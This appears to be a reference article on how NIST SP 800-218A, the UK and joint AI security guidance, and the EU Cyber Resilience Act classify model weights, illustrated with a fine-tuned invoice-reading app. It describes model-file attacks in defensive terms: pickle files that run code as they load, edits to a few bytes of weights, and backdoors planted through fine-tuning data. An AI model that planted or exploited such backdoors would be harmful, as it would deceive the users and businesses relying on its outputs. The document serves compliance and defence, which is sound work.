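# How cybersecurity frameworks and product security laws classify model weights

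## What model weights are and why their classification matters

Model weights are the numbers that a trained AI model uses to compute its outputs. A program sets them during training by running the model on many examples, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Developers save the weights to files because the model can't run without them. Companies copy these files, modify them and build them into products, much as they do with software. But security guidance and product security law developed around programs, and it is not obvious whether a file of weights is a program, part of one, or data that a program reads. A company that sells a product containing a model needs to know, because some of its legal duties depend on the answer.

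### A model with two weights

Suppose a program has to decide whether a number printed on an invoice is the total to pay. It measures how near the number stands to the word "total" (call this x₁) and how near it stands to the word "VAT" (x₂), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is one line of arithmetic:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the output is above zero, the program accepts the number as the total. If training has set w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −3, a number with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and the program accepts it. If w₂ is then changed to −5, the same number scores 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, and the program rejects it. The code for the multiplication, the addition and the comparison with zero is the same in both cases.

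Real models chain many sums like this one, with simple non-linear steps in between, so that each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) examines small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 800 million. The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and one engine can run many different models.

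### What a model package contains

Besides the weights, the software that runs a model needs the number and shape of its layers and a way to turn text into numbers. Developers therefore ship the weights with accompanying files as a model package. Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models and hosted 2.7 million in April 2026 (*PickleFuzzer*, 2026). A language model's package there usually holds one or more weight files, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model works with.

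Some packages also contain Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that early neural networks used standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely, but newer ones often have custom parts. A researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions, for example, has to ship the code for it or leave every user to rebuild it. They found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), and in 3.20% of repositories on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller sites. Once a user switches on the option to trust it, the code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. The small share of packages with custom code therefore plainly contain software, however the weights themselves are classified.

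File formats also differ in whether they separate the weights from the rest of the model. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) surveys 1,137 model artifacts from Apple's operating systems and describes several formats. One puts the architecture, weights and metadata into a single file. Another keeps the architecture and weights in separate directories. Apple's newer models express the network as a program in a special intermediate language, with the weights stored beside it. A rule that classified models file by file could therefore treat the same model differently depending on how it was saved.

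The file format also affects security, because it determines whether opening a weight file can run code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides formats into data-based and code-based ones. Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed, is data-based. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes a safetensors file as a short header followed by raw numbers, with no executable content. The example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* saves only two arrays, named "embedding" and "attention". EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* summarises an outside audit that found no critical flaw that would let a file execute arbitrary code. Pickle, Python's general-purpose method of saving objects, is code-based. A pickle file is a sequence of operations that a small virtual machine inside Python runs to rebuild the saved object, and these operations can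 import and call functions. An attacker can therefore make a model file that passes a command to the operating system as it loads. Python's official *pickle* documentation tells users never to open pickle data from an untrusted source. *DITTO* still found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. The same weights can be saved in either format and will produce the same outputs. Safetensors removes the danger of loading the file, but it does not affect what the numbers do once the engine starts to use them.

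### Why people disagree about the label

The argument for calling weights data is that a processor never executes them. In the toy model, the instructions are multiply, add and compare, and the weight −3 is a number they act on, like a price in a spreadsheet.

The case for calling weights software starts from the fact that changing them changes a model's output. On a virtual iPhone whose system protections they had bypassed, Agyemang and colleagues overwrote 16 bytes, enough for four 32-bit numbers, in the weight file of a model that iOS uses to predict a user's interactions. Seven of their eight test inputs then produced a different answer, the eighth became a 50/50 tie, and they observed no runtime check that would have caught the edit. An attacker would need very deep control of a phone to do this, so the experiment is better evidence about weights than about how exposed iPhones are. Small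 edits can also improve a model. Ahmed describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016% of the total, and raised the smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

These results are striking, but they do not settle whether weights are software. Changing the VAT rate in an accounting program's settings changes every invoice, yet nobody thinks the VAT rate is software. The opposing argument, that weights are not code because a processor does not execute them directly, has a similar flaw. A processor does not execute a Python script directly either; an interpreter reads the script and acts on it, and everyone calls the script code.

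Weights seem to differ from a VAT rate in how much of the product's behaviour depends on them and how little anyone can learn by looking at them. The same engine can read invoices or write poetry, depending on the weights and architecture description it is given. A person can check a VAT rate at a glance, and a programmer can read a script line by line, but a reviewer can make little sense of a list of a million decimals. To test whether an AI model could do better, Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of his small classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. The model did the local arithmetic well, and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It was much worse at working out what a network was for, and mistook a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs. When Ahmed shuffled the order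 of another network's output labels, the model still found which outputs belonged together but gave the wrong name to every class it interpreted. This falls well short of code review, though other models or methods may do better, since Ahmed tested one AI model on one kind of network, mostly in single runs.

Some people distinguish model weights from code by how they were made. *Wasted large language models* (2026) counts models as software, since they contain low-level instructions that a computer executes, but distinguishes them from computer code, which exists because someone wrote explicit instructions. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who in 2017 called neural networks "Software 2.0". This distinction has become harder to maintain. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that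 plays a version of the arcade game Breakout in a single reply, without tools or a training run. The network scored 517, while one with the same architecture that had been trained for 500 million steps scored 25. So at least some weights can be produced in roughly the same way as code.

Many practical decisions do not require settling whether weights are code or data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) says that "Models should be treated as code, not data" and recommends measures including signed weights and verifiable records of training. A company can follow this advice on handling weights without deciding what they are. Legislators who attach duties to the word "software" have less room to leave the question open.

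### Voluntary frameworks and binding law

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), or SP 800-218A, is the main American guidance. It supplements the Secure Software Development Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It acknowledges that AI blurs the traditional boundary between code and data, and it mentions weights as an example of "configuration parameters". The guidance doesn't need to settle where that boundary lies, because it names weights wherever a practice is meant to cover them.

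Private organisations use the NIST document voluntarily, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. It describes itself as "not a checklist to follow", and readers are meant to adapt it and leave out what does not apply to them. Contracts can give it some force, because a customer and a supplier can agree which of them will carry out each practice and how each will show that it has done so.

A company must meet the requirements of any product security law that covers its product before selling it, and authorities can fine companies that don't. Whether a law covers a product depends on the law's definitions, so a company has to know whether what it ships fits them. The EU's definition of software refers to "computer code", so whether model weights count as software is an open legal question there.

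### The Cyber Resilience Act in outline

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets mandatory cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements". The term covers software and hardware products, including components placed on the market separately, and any remote processing by the manufacturer that the products need to function. The Act applies if a product's intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect connection to a device or network, and if a company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The Act excludes some products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices, and products developed exclusively for national security or defence.

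The Act places most duties on the manufacturer, which is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A company can therefore be a product's manufacturer even if others wrote most of it. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, design the product to meet the Act's essential requirements, and deal with vulnerabilities for a defined support period. It must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free and open-source ones.

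The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. In July 2026 the Commission issued guidance with 67 practical examples to help companies prepare, which its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, describes as non-binding.

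### An invoice-reading app

For example, a European company might sell an invoice-reading app that customers install on their own computers. The app extracts the supplier, amount and bank account number from scanned invoices and passes them to the customer's accounting software. The company started with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it by training it further on a collection of invoices, which changed the weights. The app therefore ships with weights that are partly the original developer's work and partly the company's own, along with a configuration file, a tokenizer and an inference engine.

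The company's position under the CRA is clear up to a point. The app is a software product, and the company sells it under its own name, so the company is a manufacturer. The app exchanges data with other programs, and the European Union's preamble to the Act counts connections through files and programming interfaces. (Had the company offered the same function purely as a cloud service, it would have had to look first to a separate EU directive.) None of this depends on what weights are. The harder questions are about the model:

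- Does the law regulate the weights by themselves, or only as part of the app? The company would need to know this if it ever sold the fine-tuned model separately.
- How should it protect them? Someone who can alter a few bytes of the weight file might be able to make the app misread bank account numbers, with every line of code intact.
- Does the model belong in the software bill of materials, the machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software?
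- What counts as a flaw in the weights? An app that sometimes misreads a smudged invoice is making ordinary mistakes. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that a chosen input sets off, looks much more like a security vulnerability. Plenty of cases fall in between, and with a 24-hour reporting deadline the company would do well to think about them in advance.
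- Who answers for the upstream model? Its developer may have published it free of charge and promised nothing. The CRA has a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support open-source projects over the long term, but it is not obvious that the developer of an open-weight model is one.

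## How secure-development guidance treats weights: NIST SP 800-218A and its counterparts

SP 800-218A supplements NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which lists what software producers should do to keep vulnerabilities out of their products and deal with those that get through. Booth and colleagues kept this list, which NIST wrote for ordinary programs, and added advice on AI models where they thought it was needed. Weights therefore come up in several places, and the guidance treats them differently from place to place.

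### The framework and its AI supplement

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page sorts the practices into four groups. "Prepare the Organization" (PO) covers the people, processes and tools a company needs before it develops anything. "Protect the Software" (PS) covers protecting every component from tampering and unauthorised access. "Produce Well-Secured Software" (PW) covers design, coding and testing, and "Respond to Vulnerabilities" (RV) covers the flaws that remain after release. Each practice has numbered tasks, so PS.1.3 is the third task under the first practice in the PS group. The tasks describe outcomes, and the company chooses the methods.

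SP 800-218A is a Community Profile, NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to one kind of use. It reproduces the tasks of SSDF version 1.1, marks those it changes or adds, and gives each task a high, medium or low priority. It also lists recommendations, which an organisation should carry out, and considerations, which it should only think about. The considerations include some of the strictest ideas about weights.

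The supplement covers the development of generative AI and of "dual-use foundation models", which are very large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Development includes fine-tuning a model and building it into other software. The invoice company does both, so the guidance applies to it if its model is generative, for example one that writes out the supplier and the amount as text. Most of the advice would suit other kinds of model just as well. Deployment and operation are out of scope, which matters for a company whose product runs on other people's computers.

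NIST wrote the supplement because Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required a companion to the SSDF for these kinds of AI. The order also gave a legal definition of a model weight. NIST held a workshop in January 2024, published a draft on 29 April and issued the final version on 26 July. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the guidance. SP 800-218A cites NIST's responsibilities under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 as its legal basis, not the order. In April 2026 NIST still presented the document as final, and one of the agency's newer projects, described below, builds on it.

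### What the supplement says about code and data

NIST SP 800-218A describes the boundary between code and data as blurred and does not try to redraw it. Where it separates weights from the rest of a model, it does so by how well a developer can trace them. Developers can version and reproduce the source code that defines a model's architecture with the usual software methods, but they often can't record everything that went into the training and fine-tuning that produce the final weights. The publication advises developers to apply secure development practices in full where possible and as far as possible elsewhere, and to document which parts and artifacts the practices do not cover.

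The two-weight model from the previous section shows the difference. If someone changes the multiplication into an addition, the version history will show who did it, when, and perhaps why. If w₂ comes out of training as −3 rather than −2.9, the only explanation is the whole training run, including every example in it. This seems a better reason to treat weights separately than the fact that a processor does not execute them, because it affects what a developer can check.

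The introduction to SP 800-218A gives model weights as an example of configuration parameters, while PS.1.3 lists weights and "configuration parameter data" side by side, as if they were separate things. A lawyer could use this inconsistency in an argument, but it does little harm in voluntary guidance, since a company that protects both has followed the advice on either reading.

The table below lists the tasks most relevant to weights. PO.5.3, PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 name weights directly, and the others refer to AI models and their components. SP 800-218A does not label weights as code or data, so the last column is based on the wording of each task and the practice it belongs to.

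| Task | Priority | Subject | How it handles weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Monitoring development environments | As a separate asset, listed with datasets and model interfaces |
| PS.1.1 | High | Access to stored code | As code |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protecting weights and configuration parameters | As a separate asset |
| PS.2.1 | Medium | Hashes or signatures for releases | As part of a software release |
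| PS.3.1 | Low | Archiving releases | As part of a software release |
| PS.3.2 | Medium | Provenance | As a software component, and partly as sensitive data |
| PW.4.4 | High | Checking acquired components | As third-party software |
| PW.7.2 and PW.8.2 | High | Scanning and testing | As code |
| RV.1.3 | Medium | Vulnerability disclosure policy | As software |
| RV.2.2 | High | Responding to vulnerabilities | As software that may be expensive to rebuild |

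### Storing weights and controlling access

Under PS.1.1, which comes from the original framework, an organisation should store "all forms of code" so that only the people and tools that need access have it. SP 800-218A adds that "secure code storage should include AI models, model weights, pipelines, reward models" and other elements that need protection, so it treats weights as code for storage purposes. The elements need not all be stored in the same place or by the same mechanism, which is sensible because a weight file can be far too large for source-code repositories.

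The next two tasks are new. PS.1.2 protects the data used for training, testing and fine-tuning. PS.1.3 protects weights and configuration parameters, and recommends keeping them apart from that data. SP 800-218A also includes weights in PS.1.1, the task about code, which would have been enough if they were simply code. PS.1.2 could have been widened to include them if they were simply data. SP 800-218A also changes the title of the parent practice to cover "all forms of code and data".

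A separate task for weights is useful because an organisation can restrict access to them more tightly than to its source code without disrupting work. Programmers have to read and edit code, but developers rarely need to look at individual weights. Under PS.1.1, an organisation should allow only indirect access to weights, for instance through a service that runs the model and returns its outputs, and should consider preventing all human access to them. PS.1.3 adds measures in proportion to the risk, including encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. PW.1.1, a task on threat modelling, lists the theft of weights as one of the threats to plan for.

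Much of this advice assumes that the weights are secret, but the invoice company's are not. Anyone can download the original model, and every customer gets a copy of the fine-tuned one. The company can't restrict customers to indirect access once the app is on their computers. SP 800-218A partly allows for this, since PS.1.3 calls for monitoring the integrity of weights in every case but their confidentiality only for closed models.

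So the company would adapt the tasks, as the guidance invites it to. It can drop most of the measures against theft and focus on controlling who can write to the weight file before release. This means following PO.5.1's recommendations to limit access to the training pipeline and to the model registry, where a team stores successive versions of its models, and to record each change there. The company should also store its collection of customers' invoices in a separate location, because those documents are confidential even though the model is not.

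### Releasing and archiving a model

PS.2.1 is meant to let customers check that the software they received is what the producer released. SP 800-218A extends it to models: a producer should supply cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, and signatures for changes to the model, so that altered files can be detected. This treats a model like any other part of a release, so the invoice company would publish a hash for its weight file as well as for the installer. The supplement does not specify who should check the file after installation or how often, and a single check during installation would miss edits made to the weights a month later.

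Under PS.3.1, producers should archive what they need to investigate a release later. For models, this includes the reasons for choosing a particular model, the versions of the tools that prepared the data, and documentation of the entire training process. The task has only a low priority, which seems inconsistent with the point about traceability. Programmers can often rebuild a lost version of a program from its source code, but repeating a training run may produce slightly different weights even with good records, so a company needs to keep the weight file as well. The invoice company would only have to store one extra file for each release. It would also want an unmodified copy of the original open-weight model, in case the developer replaces or removes it.

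The provenance task, PS.3.2, recommends tracking the origins of a model, its components and its derivatives, including the libraries and pipelines that built it. A fine-tuned model is a derivative, so the invoice company's record should cover the upstream model and whatever has been disclosed about how its developer trained it. The task lists disclosing the provenance of the training data only as a consideration. The original task mentions software bills of materials as one place to keep such records, and treats the recorded items as components of a software release.

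A second recommendation under PS.3.2 treats weights much more like data. An organisation should track models trained on sensitive data, such as payment card details or other personal information, and decide whether to limit access to those models to people who may already see the data. The concern is that a model can reveal parts of its training data. The invoices used for fine-tuning contain names, addresses and bank account numbers, and the company is about to give the weights to every customer. It can't restrict access this way and still sell an installable app, so it would have to deal with the problem earlier, by replacing the personal details with invented ones before fine-tuning or by testing whether the model ever reproduces them.

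That is probably the most awkward result of applying the supplement to this product. A company that thought of its weights purely as code would check whether anyone could tamper with them but might never consider what information someone could extract from them.

### Checking someone else's model

PW.4.4 is the most important task for the invoice company, because most of its model is someone else's work. The original task is to verify that third-party software components meet the organisation's requirements. SP 800-218A applies it to existing AI models and other acquired parts, including "adaptation layers", small sets of additional weights that modify a larger model. An organisation should verify the integrity, provenance and security of all of these before using them, and scan and thoroughly test acquired models for vulnerabilities and malicious content.

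Some of these checks are much harder than others. The company can confirm in seconds that its download matches a hash the upstream developer published. Checking provenance depends on what the developer discloses. Security is the hardest to check, because a backdoor may respond only to an input that the testers never try. Booth and colleagues do not say how much testing would be thorough. They acknowledge that the supplement covers the "what" and not the "how", and mention that NIST was considering adding implementation examples in a future version. Such examples would help a company with two machine-learning engineers.

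The supplement pays surprisingly little attention to file formats. It addresses the danger that a pickle file will run an attacker's code under PW.6.1, a low-priority task about compilers and build tools, where it merely suggests that organisations consider secure methods of saving models. PW.7.2 gives high priority to scanning all models for malware, which would catch some of the same attacks, but a scanner has to recognise the malicious code, whereas a company that accepts only a data-based format avoids this kind of attack altogether. Insisting on safetensors is among the cheapest protections available to the invoice company, which could reasonably give it a much higher priority than the supplement does.

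PW.7.2 is also an odd place to cover models, because the practice it belongs to is about reviewing human-readable code. Ahmed's experiments showed that weights are hard to interpret even for a capable AI model. Scanning a model for backdoors differs from reading code, and putting both under the same heading may make a company too confident in the result.

PW.8, the practice on testing executable code, fits better. SP 800-218A recommends including AI models in code-testing policies, with methods such as penetration testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). It also recommends that organisations test a model again whenever they retrain it or add new sources of data. PW.8 defines executable code as binaries, bytecode and source code that runs directly, plus anything else "that an organization deems executable". An organisation can therefore decide whether weights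 are executable code, but the recommendation to test them applies either way.

The invoice company should therefore repeat its security tests after each round of fine-tuning, as well as measure accuracy. A model that has become better at reading smudged totals could also have learned from a planted example to misread one supplier's bank account number.

### Responding to a flaw

The tasks on vulnerability response mostly treat a model as software that is hard to fix. RV.1.3 recommends including AI model vulnerabilities in an organisation's policy for disclosing and repairing flaws. A programmer can often fix a bug in code by changing a line, but fixing a flaw in the weights may require another training run. Under RV.2.2, organisations should therefore take the time and cost of rebuilding a model into account when responding to vulnerabilities, and set criteria in advance for when to stop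 using it and when to return to an earlier version. They should also consider being ready to carry on without the model at any time.

The invoice company could meet this last point by letting customers switch the model off and type in the details by hand. It can also roll back to an earlier version if it has kept its old releases, which is another reason to take the low-priority archiving task seriously. But an earlier version may have the same flaw, particularly if the flaw came from the upstream model.

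Some of the response tasks are a poor fit for an installed product. RV.1.1 recommends logging, monitoring and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs. A company that runs its own cloud service can do that, but the invoice company never sees what its customers scan, and most of them would object if it did. It could keep the logs on the customer's machine and ask for them when someone reports a problem, but it would learn of an attack much later. RV.3.1 includes a suggestion that is easier to follow: keeping the training and fine-tuning data, which can help find the root cause of a flaw. The invoice company can keep its own invoices, but not whatever data the upstream developer used.

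### What commenters asked for

NIST accepted comments on the draft until 2 June 2024 and published the final version less than eight weeks later. Two comments bear on how far the supplement should depart from ordinary software guidance.

M3AAWG, an industry association of more than 200 institutions that works against online abuse, suggested framing SP 800-218A around an AI development life cycle in its *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*. This would bring out the steps that ordinary software does not have. NIST kept the general software life cycle for consistency with the SSDF, but encouraged organisations that use a machine-learning life cycle to adapt the guidance to it. The final version does recommend controls "throughout the AI development life cycle, extending beyond the traditional SDLC" (the software development life cycle). That recommendation does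 not appear in the draft text reproduced by another commenter, OpenPolicy.

M3AAWG also pointed out that most organisations will get their models from somebody else, and said more detail on supply chains was essential. The final version gives limited help with this. It includes the checks in PW.4.4 and says that a customer and its suppliers can agree on who will carry out each practice. But the developer of an open-weight model has usually published it under a standard licence for thousands of users, and is unlikely to negotiate with one invoice company. M3AAWG's criticism still seems right for companies in that position.

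Its other requests went mostly unmet. NIST declined to treat AI-written source code differently, saying that organisations should check all source code before use. NIST also limited the guidance to cybersecurity and referred readers to its other publications for wider effects on people and society.

OpenPolicy (2024) wanted much more automation and continuous monitoring. OpenPolicy is a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking. It said it was working with firms including HiddenLayer and Cranium, which sell AI security products, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its comment rewrites the draft task by task, so its proposals can be compared with the final version. NIST did not adopt its wording for the early tasks. For example, OpenPolicy wanted PO.1.1 to tell organisations to update their security requirements continuously, but the final version still tells them to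 maintain those requirements over time. But PO.5.1, on protecting development environments, had two pieces of AI advice in the draft as OpenPolicy quoted it and has seven in the final version. One addition is to continuously monitor training activity and changes to models in the registry, which is directly relevant to weights. Other commenters may have asked for the same thing, so it is hard to say how much OpenPolicy influenced the change.

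OpenPolicy also asked NIST to address risks beyond a model's development, but NIST narrowed the guidance instead. The draft recommended limiting the resources that a model's users consume, and the final version restricts this to use "during model development". The change makes the document cleaner but leaves the invoice company with little advice about protecting weights once they are on a customer's machine.

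### The British code, ETSI and the joint guidance

Other governments' guidance also mentions weights without settling what they are. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from more than a dozen other countries. It lists models, data, prompts and software as different kinds of asset to track and protect. It also recommends computing hashes or signatures of model files, such as weights, as soon as training ends. This resembles PS.2.1 but starts earlier, so a developer can detect a change made between training and release, whereas a hash first computed at release would record the altered file.

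In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partners in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which covers deployment, the stage that SP 800-218A leaves out. It tells organisations to keep all forms of code and "artifacts" under version control, and it counts models and parameters as artifacts, along with configurations, data and tests. PS.1.1 extends code storage to weights, whereas the joint guidance puts weights in a separate category that gets the same protection as code. It also advises organisations to isolate the place where weights are stored and to use hardware protection where feasible, among other measures specific to weights. The guidance is meant for organisations that run a model on their own systems. That describes the invoice company's customers better than the company itself, but a small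 firm that installs an app to read its invoices is unlikely to buy a hardware security module for it.

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, has thirteen principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. It counts anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, including a company that fine-tunes one. Developers should give recipients cryptographic hashes for model components and apply proportionate protections to training data or weights that could be confidential. That provision groups weights with data because both can be confidential, and the final principle also covers the disposal of data and models together. The code treats a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model, which calls for new security testing, much as PW.8.2 calls for testing after retraining.

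The code is voluntary, although it phrases its main provisions as requirements. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on it in 2025 (TS 104 223) and later a European Standard (EN 304 223). For the invoice company, the ETSI version may be more useful than the American guidance, since European customers can name a European Standard in a contract. The standard is not itself law, and following it gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the CRA only if the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose. ETSI wrote it to turn the British code into a standard, not to fill in the details of the CRA.

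### NIST's overlays and cybersecurity profile

Two further NIST projects that will deal with weights were unfinished in late 2026. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. NIST renamed its current projects, including these two, but not its existing publications, so SP 800-218A keeps its title.

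The first project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay selects the controls that suit a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page describes planned overlays for five situations, including adapting a generative model, fine-tuning a predictive one, and developing models. It lists training and test data, model weights, and configuration settings as examples of system components that the overlays will address. Weights are thus a separate component from configuration here, unlike in the introduction to SP 800-218A.

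The overlays will draw on SP 800-218A. For the developers' overlay, NIST plans to map SP 800-53 controls to the "critical-for-security model artifacts" that it says SP 800-218A identifies. The word "artifact" is broad enough to cover weight files, datasets and scripts.

NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. But by January 2026 it had only an annotated outline for a workshop, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covering a general introduction and the overlay on predictive AI. That outline was still the most recent text on the project page when NIST updated the page in October.

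The second project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes for whole organisations, to AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, follows the structure of the framework's version 2.0. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The project has since been renamed, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists three working sessions in April and May 2026. In November, the page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

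Whether weights count as code or data could cause more difficulty under the Cybersecurity Framework than under SP 800-218A, because the Framework has separate outcomes for inventories of data and inventories of software, services and systems. An organisation that divides its records this way has to decide where to enter a model. It is probably most practical to list the model with the software and note any sensitive training data in the data inventory, so that the people responsible for each inventory know the model exists. If each team assumes that the other has recorded the weights, neither will monitor them.

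### The revision of the SSDF

The framework that SP 800-218A builds on is also changing. President Trump ordered NIST to update it in Executive Order 14306 of June 2025. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) came out as a draft on 17 December 2025. NIST planned to issue the final version by 31 March 2026, but in April its page for the framework still showed the December draft as the latest news, and version 1.1 was still the final text.

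The draft adds two practices, PO.6 on improving security processes over time and PS.4 on making updates robust and reliable. Under PS.4, producers should test updates and deliver them responsibly, and preferably let customers control any changes to the software and its configuration.

PS.4 could matter for the invoice app. Suppose the company sends out new weights that read most invoices better but fail on those from one customer's largest supplier. The customer's payments start to go wrong, although the program has not changed and the customer may not know about the update. If the company treats new weights as an ordinary data refresh, it may send them without asking. Treating them as a software update is better for weights that decide where money goes, because under PS.4 the company would test them first and ideally let the customer postpone them.

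SP 800-218A builds on version 1.1, so it has no AI advice for PO.6 or PS.4. Unless NIST revises it, companies will have to work out for themselves how those practices apply to AI. The draft's general text says that vulnerabilities include weaknesses due to configuration settings, mistaken assumptions about trust, and outdated risk analysis, as well as coding errors. On that reading, a flaw doesn't have to be in code to count, which makes it easier to classify a backdoor in the weights as a vulnerability.

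### What makes the guidance binding

For a few years the US government came close to making the SSDF compulsory for its suppliers. A 2022 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-22-18, required federal agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's guidance. The standard form that suppliers signed was based on the general framework. PS.1.3, the task devoted to weights, appears only in the AI supplement, so a supplier could sign the form without considering that task.

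The requirement ended on 23 January 2026. Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) made each agency head responsible for deciding how to check the security of products on the agency's network. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware and develop their own assurance policies. They should also check suppliers against secure development principles, and they may keep using the old form. SecurityWeek notes that they may also keep using software bills of materials.

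This makes compliance easier but less predictable for a supplier. If the invoice company sold its app to three American agencies, one might ask for the form, another for nothing, and the third for evidence that the company had followed SP 800-218A for the model. Such a condition binds the supplier if the agency writes it into the contract, but the January memorandum doesn't require agencies to do so.

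A general purchasing rule could still return. Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk Based Approach* points to FAR Case 2023-002, an open proposal to amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal contracts. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 includes a separate mandate for the Pentagon. Defence suppliers may therefore face binding AI security requirements before other contractors do.

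Private organisations can use as much or as little of the SP 800-53 overlays as they like, but federal agencies must choose security controls for their own systems from SP 800-53 under a mandatory standard, FIPS 200. An agency that runs a model therefore already has to apply that catalogue, and a finished overlay would show how to do so for weights. The agency would probably pass some of that work on to its suppliers.

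None of this guidance creates a duty for the invoice company in Europe. The company can use SP 800-218A to organise its work, and the resulting records can help show that it complies with the Cyber Resilience Act. But following American guidance does not give it a presumption of conformity with EU law.

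## Whether the Cyber Resilience Act counts weights as software

NIST could advise companies on protecting weights without deciding what weights are, but the Cyber Resilience Act covers only software and hardware, so a company that sells weights needs to know whether they count as either. The Act's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), doesn't mention model weights. The answer depends on a series of definitions that ends with the words "computer code", which the Act doesn't define.

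### The definitions

Article 3(1) limits products with digital elements to software and hardware, and their remote data processing. Components count as products if a company places them on the market separately. Under Article 3(4), software is the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". An electronic information system is any system that can process, store or transmit digital data, such as a laptop or a server. Hardware must be physical, so a file of weights can be a product in its own right only if it is software.

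Article 3(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. If weights are not software, they are not a component under this definition, even though they are a component of the invoice app in the everyday sense and the app is useless without them.

A product must also pass the test in Article 2(1), which requires an intended or foreseeable data connection to a device or network. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's final guidance, a data connection means that a source deliberately encodes information and the destination can decode it. A weight file on a disk doesn't connect to anything, but neither does a software library until another program calls it. The Act's preamble lists files among the ways products can connect, and it includes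 products that connect only indirectly. So if weights are software, this test would rarely exclude them, and whether the Act covers them depends almost entirely on whether they count as "code".

### What the Commission means by computer code

The European Commission published a draft of its guidance in March 2026. Section 2.3 of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that computer code "can generally mean" either machine code or source code. Machine code is a set of binary instructions that a processor executes directly. Source code is a set of instructions and statements in a programming language that a computer must compile or interpret before executing. The Act can cover software in either form.

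In the two-weight model from the start of this reference, the line that multiplies and adds is source code, and a compiler can turn it into machine code. A separate file that holds the numbers 2 and −3 is neither source code nor machine code, and the same is true of a safetensors file with 800 million numbers.

The Commission's two categories leave some gaps. Java programs, for example, usually ship as bytecode, a list of instructions for a virtual machine. Bytecode fits neither category exactly, because processors don't execute it directly and programmers don't normally write it by hand. Java programs are still clearly software, and the draft adds that it makes no difference whether code is uncompiled, compiled or interpreted. The word "generally" also leaves room for other forms of code. But bytecode and both of the Commission's categories consist of instructions, and weights contain none,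 so the gaps give less support for counting weights as software than they might seem to.

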